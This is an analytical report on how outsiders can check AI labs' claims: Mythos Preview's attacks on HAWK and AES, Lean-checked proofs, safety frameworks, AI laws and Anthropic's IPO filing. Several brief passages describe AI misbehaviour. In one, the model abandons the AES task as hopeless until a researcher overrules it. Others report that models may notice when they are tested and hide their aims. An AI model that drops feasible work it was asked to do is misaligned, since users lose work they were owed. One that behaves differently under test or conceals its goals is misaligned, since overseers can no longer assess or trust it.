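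HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. The US standards agency NIST is considering it for use once quantum computers can break today's schemes. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found, in about 60 hours, a hidden symmetry in its mathematics that makes signatures easier to forge. For HAWK's smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

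Outsiders can test this claim by using Anthropic's published demonstration code to create a new key and see whether the attack recovers it. Anthropic also sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and to NIST's public mailing list in July. The people who received it were the best able to find a mistake and had a reason to look for one.

The other main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate its safety margin. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attacker would still need about 2^105 encrypted messages, a number with 32 digits. Nobody can run such an attack, so experts have to check it by reading the argument.

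Mythos Preview produced the AES attack in a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident in it, and they also consulted academics. The AES result is therefore less certain than the HAWK one, which anyone can check by running a program.

Anthropic describes the AES discovery as almost entirely autonomous, and its published prompts show what the researcher contributed. At first the model gave up, saying there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible, chose the seven-round version as the target, and later refused when it proposed switching to another cipher. None of this was mathematical help, but a less persistent user would probably have ended up with nothing, which outsiders can't learn from checking the finished attack.

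The two results also provide little evidence of how often the model fails. Anthropic calls them the strongest attacks it has found so far, and each cost about $100,000 at its usual prices. It mentions smaller gains against three other designs but doesn't say how many ciphers the model made no progress on. A sceptic can confirm both successes but can't tell whether the model succeeds in half its attempts or one in fifty.

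### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can remove most of the doubt about a result like the AES attack by writing the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean. The author states the theorem and every step in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. Anyone can rerun the check, which works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

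People still have to read the statement of the theorem. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A mistake in translating a famous problem into the formal language can produce a theorem that is true but worthless in the same way, and it may be hard to spot among pages of definitions. Readers also need to check that the author has not assumed the difficult part or left a step to be proved later.

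In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many included Lean proofs, which a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Checking all the manuscripts by hand would take one person about 120 years if each needed as much work as the AES attack, which took two people a month to check.

If a Lean proof passes the checker and correctly states the theorem, outsiders can know that the theorem holds without access to the model or trust in OpenAI. This is unusually strong evidence about a restricted model's output, but it does not show how much the model did alone. A mathematician could have chosen the problem, suggested the method or repaired a faulty step.

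Outsiders also can't tell from the number 722 how often the model succeeds. It solved 72% of the problems if it attempted 1,000, but fewer than 1% if it attempted 100,000, in which case the result depended heavily on OpenAI's ability to discard the failures. To estimate the model's ability, outsiders would need the full list of problems attempted, the computing used on each, and a record of human help. OpenAI could commit to such a list in advance by publishing its hash.

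### Who discovered the enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that they had been studying the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude.

Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as described, but their experiments cannot settle this dispute. The enzymes would behave the same way whether Claude proposed the central idea, filled in a missing step, or restated what the Copenhagen group had told it. Anthropic's word "helped" could describe any of these, though a reader unaware of the earlier work would probably imagine a larger contribution.

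The researchers' conversations with Claude would be better evidence, because they could show what the researchers already knew, what Claude added, and which of its suggestions failed. The group's dated notes would help establish what the group knew beforehand. Scientists who expect to share unpublished work with a model can protect themselves by first giving a hash of their notes to someone outside the project, who can later confirm when it arrived.

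## Written commitments, prospectuses and the law on false claims

AI labs describe their models in safety frameworks, launch announcements and, when they sell shares, prospectuses. A lab may lose some reputation if it exaggerates in a blog post, but it may owe investors billions of dollars if it misleads them in a prospectus. Investors sue companies for hiding dangers but hardly ever for exaggerating them, so the favorable claims in a prospectus are more reliable than its warnings.

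### Frameworks that labs can rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It sets out a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, rules for regular risk reports, and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It also drops an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. To judge whether Anthropic has kept its word, outsiders must now assess both how dangerous the model is and how far Anthropic leads its competitors.

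Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and revised it four times between 2 April and 8 July. Two revisions came in the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. A threshold is weaker evidence if the lab can change it between models. However, a company may revise a policy just to clarify it, and readers can compare the versions because Anthropic publishes the old ones.

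In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without meeting that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, it had not written the more detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. Anthropic discussed the removal of the earlier promise in a marked-up PDF on its website but did not explicitly mention it in the main version history.

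OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the overall risk would not rise much.

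Both labs have thus left themselves free to respond to competitors. Relaxing a restriction once rivals catch up is consistent with the third test, but this freedom also lets a lab justify restricting a model by citing its framework and releasing one by citing its rivals.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. These scores measure the quality of the documents, and a company could behave more or less cautiously than its framework requires.

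### When a framework becomes binding

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives such documents some legal weight. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

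The law also forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. This covers overstating the risk as well as understating it. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a lab that sincerely overrated its model would probably not be in violation.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban. The definition requires a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was largely about people who might use the model to attack others, and a statement exaggerating that kind of danger might fall outside the ban.

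Anthropic has also written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Violating that policy is therefore not automatically illegal, although lying about it could be.

An early dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. A lab can benefit from ambiguity in its own rules even when the law requires it to follow them.

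Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. The publicity from a case would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

| Rule | Status at the end of November 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
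|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework; make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; give regulators access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
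| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties begin in January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Maintain internal controls; work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements as well as missing reports. Illinois will add audits from 2028.

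The European Union has the strongest power to check a lab's claims. Its AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's own information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses or supplies misleading information. For Anthropic, the fine could reach 3% of a year's revenue, or about $1 billion.

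Companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. Companies must comply with the act whether or not they sign the code. But the AI Office is looking for excessive risk, so it has little reason to spend time showing that a restricted model is ordinary.

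The White House accord includes no penalties, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still take action against a company that falsely claimed to be following it. The FTC has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception.

Some labs have asked for new laws. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and disclose the results. Anthropic already does much of this, so it might profit from such a law, as Yandle's bootleggers did from bans on Sunday liquor sales. The proposed rules would also make Anthropic's warnings easier to check.

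### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file Form S-1, a registration statement that contains the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages (28%) concern risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages (14%) to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, a September account of Anthropic's leaked draft.

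In the most quoted passage, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse, copy or weaponise AI systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, set this warning beside Dario Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

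A commentary on The State of AI argued before the filing that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to put its beliefs in a document signed by its officers and directors. The argument is reasonable, but the warning in the filing is weaker evidence of those beliefs than it seems, because Anthropic's lawyers had reason to include it whether or not anyone at the company believed it. Amodei and other employees had already spoken publicly about human extinction. If Anthropic had left the subject out, investors could later have accused it of hiding a risk that its chief executive took seriously.

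The S-1's wording is also milder than Anthropic's public warnings. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, it had little reason to tone it down in the document it used to sell them shares. But a company that wanted to impress the public with the danger without worrying investors would have written much the same thing.

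| Subject | What Anthropic or its leaders told the public | What Anthropic told investors in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% | A conditional warning about AI in general |
| Hacking | The main reason for restricting Mythos Preview | Criminals could misuse the models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure |
| Lead over rivals | Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model | The differences between advanced models may narrow |
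| Safeguards | Strong enough to release Fable 5 to everyone | Safety techniques may fail, and models may hide their aims |
| Insurance | Not a theme of the model launches | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe |

The warning about hacking appears in both places. In the S-1, Anthropic also pointed to its guardrails and trusted access programmes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This account is consistent by the seventh test, which compares what a lab tells different audiences. Anthropic also discussed the data retention problems around Fable, which supports its earlier claim that keeping customers' data had a commercial cost.

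The two statements about rivals don't strictly conflict, because a company can be ahead in June and fear losing its lead. But customers heard mainly that the company was ahead, while investors also heard that its lead might be short.

The admissions that could have deterred investors are more informative than the warning about extinction. Anthropic conceded that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also disclosed that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. A lab that depends so heavily on new models gives up substantial revenue when it withholds one for several months, unless it lacks the computing power to serve more customers. This makes it somewhat more believable that Anthropic's delays are a sacrifice.

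In the September draft, Anthropic also admitted that models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety. It called safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't say how much it spends. It had separately said that safety took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one sample week in July. Investors who wanted to know what the company gave up for safety would have found a spending figure more useful than the draft's several pages on possible disasters.

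Anthropic's promises about slowing down differed more sharply. Zvi read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised, without that condition, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. Eleven days later the company postponed training its next model without waiting for its competitors. This went further than Zvi's reading of the S-1 had suggested, though only by weeks.

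OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so nobody can yet compare its marketing with one. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but Sam Altman then signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Safak reported that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027.

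### Why issuers warn too much

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If it had hidden a serious problem and the price fell to $63 when the problem became public, investors could claim up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion in total. The company could reduce that sum by showing that something else caused part of the fall. Nobody would have a comparable claim if Anthropic had instead warned about a disaster that never happened.

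Warnings also help a company defend its forecasts. American law gives listed companies special protection for forward-looking statements. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts may still excuse a forecast in an offering if it came with specific and prominent warnings. Another paragraph of risks is easy to add and might defeat a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

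The SEC does not check whether each risk is real. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may still ask a company to substantiate a claim or say more about a risk. Anthropic had filed five confidential amendments by October. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after it finishes its review. Those letters could show whether staff asked for evidence for claims such as Claude's "fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* found in the same document as the warnings.

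A risk factor can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let such a claim proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible security problems without mentioning one it had already discovered in its Google+ network. This gave Anthropic a reason to cite its models' actual cybersecurity incidents in its S-1, and those disclosures are better evidence than statements about what AI "could" do.

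Warnings made outside the prospectus can increase a lab's legal risk. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The plaintiffs in such a case can quote a lab's own warnings to show that it knew. This risk discourages true warnings more than false ones, because a lab whose model is harmless is less likely to cause harm that anyone could sue over. The risk of a lawsuit therefore does not make a lab's warnings more believable.

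### Cases over exaggerated AI

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 applies to private share sales as well as public ones, so it already covers OpenAI. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and statements that omit something needed to make them "not misleading". Unlike section 11, it requires proof that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly.

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, using separate rules for investment advisers. One adviser, Delphia, had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but it had no such system. Delphia paid $225,000, and another adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, workers overseas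 completed nearly all of them by hand.

The FTC can act against deceptive claims to customers. Workado advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but the FTC said it was 53% accurate in tests on general text, little better than chance. In 2025 the company agreed to stop making such claims without evidence.

In each case, officials could compare a specific claim with a record or a test. A slogan like "Welcome to the AGI era" is much harder to prosecute, because courts usually treat vague boasts as puffery that no sensible buyer relies on. A claim that a model has found thousands of serious flaws is specific enough to prosecute, but outsiders would need the lab's internal results to disprove it, which regulators can demand but customers and journalists can't.

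These companies had exaggerated how useful their products were. A lab that invented a danger to attract customers could face the same rules, because a claim that a model can break into any computer is also a claim about what the product does. Officials would have to show that the statement was misleading and mattered to buyers or investors. That would be easier if the lab had put a specific number in a sales presentation than if it had expressed a general fear about the future.

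### True warnings that also promote

Under SB 53, the FTC's rules and Rule 10b-5, a violation depends on a false or misleading statement. A lab that gives an accurate warning and states its relevant limits does not break these rules merely because it hopes to profit. A lab could break them with a half-truth, such as citing danger as the reason for a restriction while concealing that the main reason was a shortage of computers.

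American securities law temporarily restricts some promotion, even when it is accurate. Before a company publicly files its registration statement, it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. In 2004 the software company Salesforce had to postpone its listing after its chief executive cooperated with a New York Times article during this "quiet period".

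When Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June, it used a rule that permits only a few basic facts. It said that it had submitted a draft and had not yet set the price or number of shares, and it did not mention Claude. Eight days later, it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and said much more. The law generally lets a company keep giving customers the kind of factual product information it has regularly given them. A warning to hospitals about Mythos 5 would probably have qualified, but the same warning in a presentation to prospective shareholders might not have, even if it was true.
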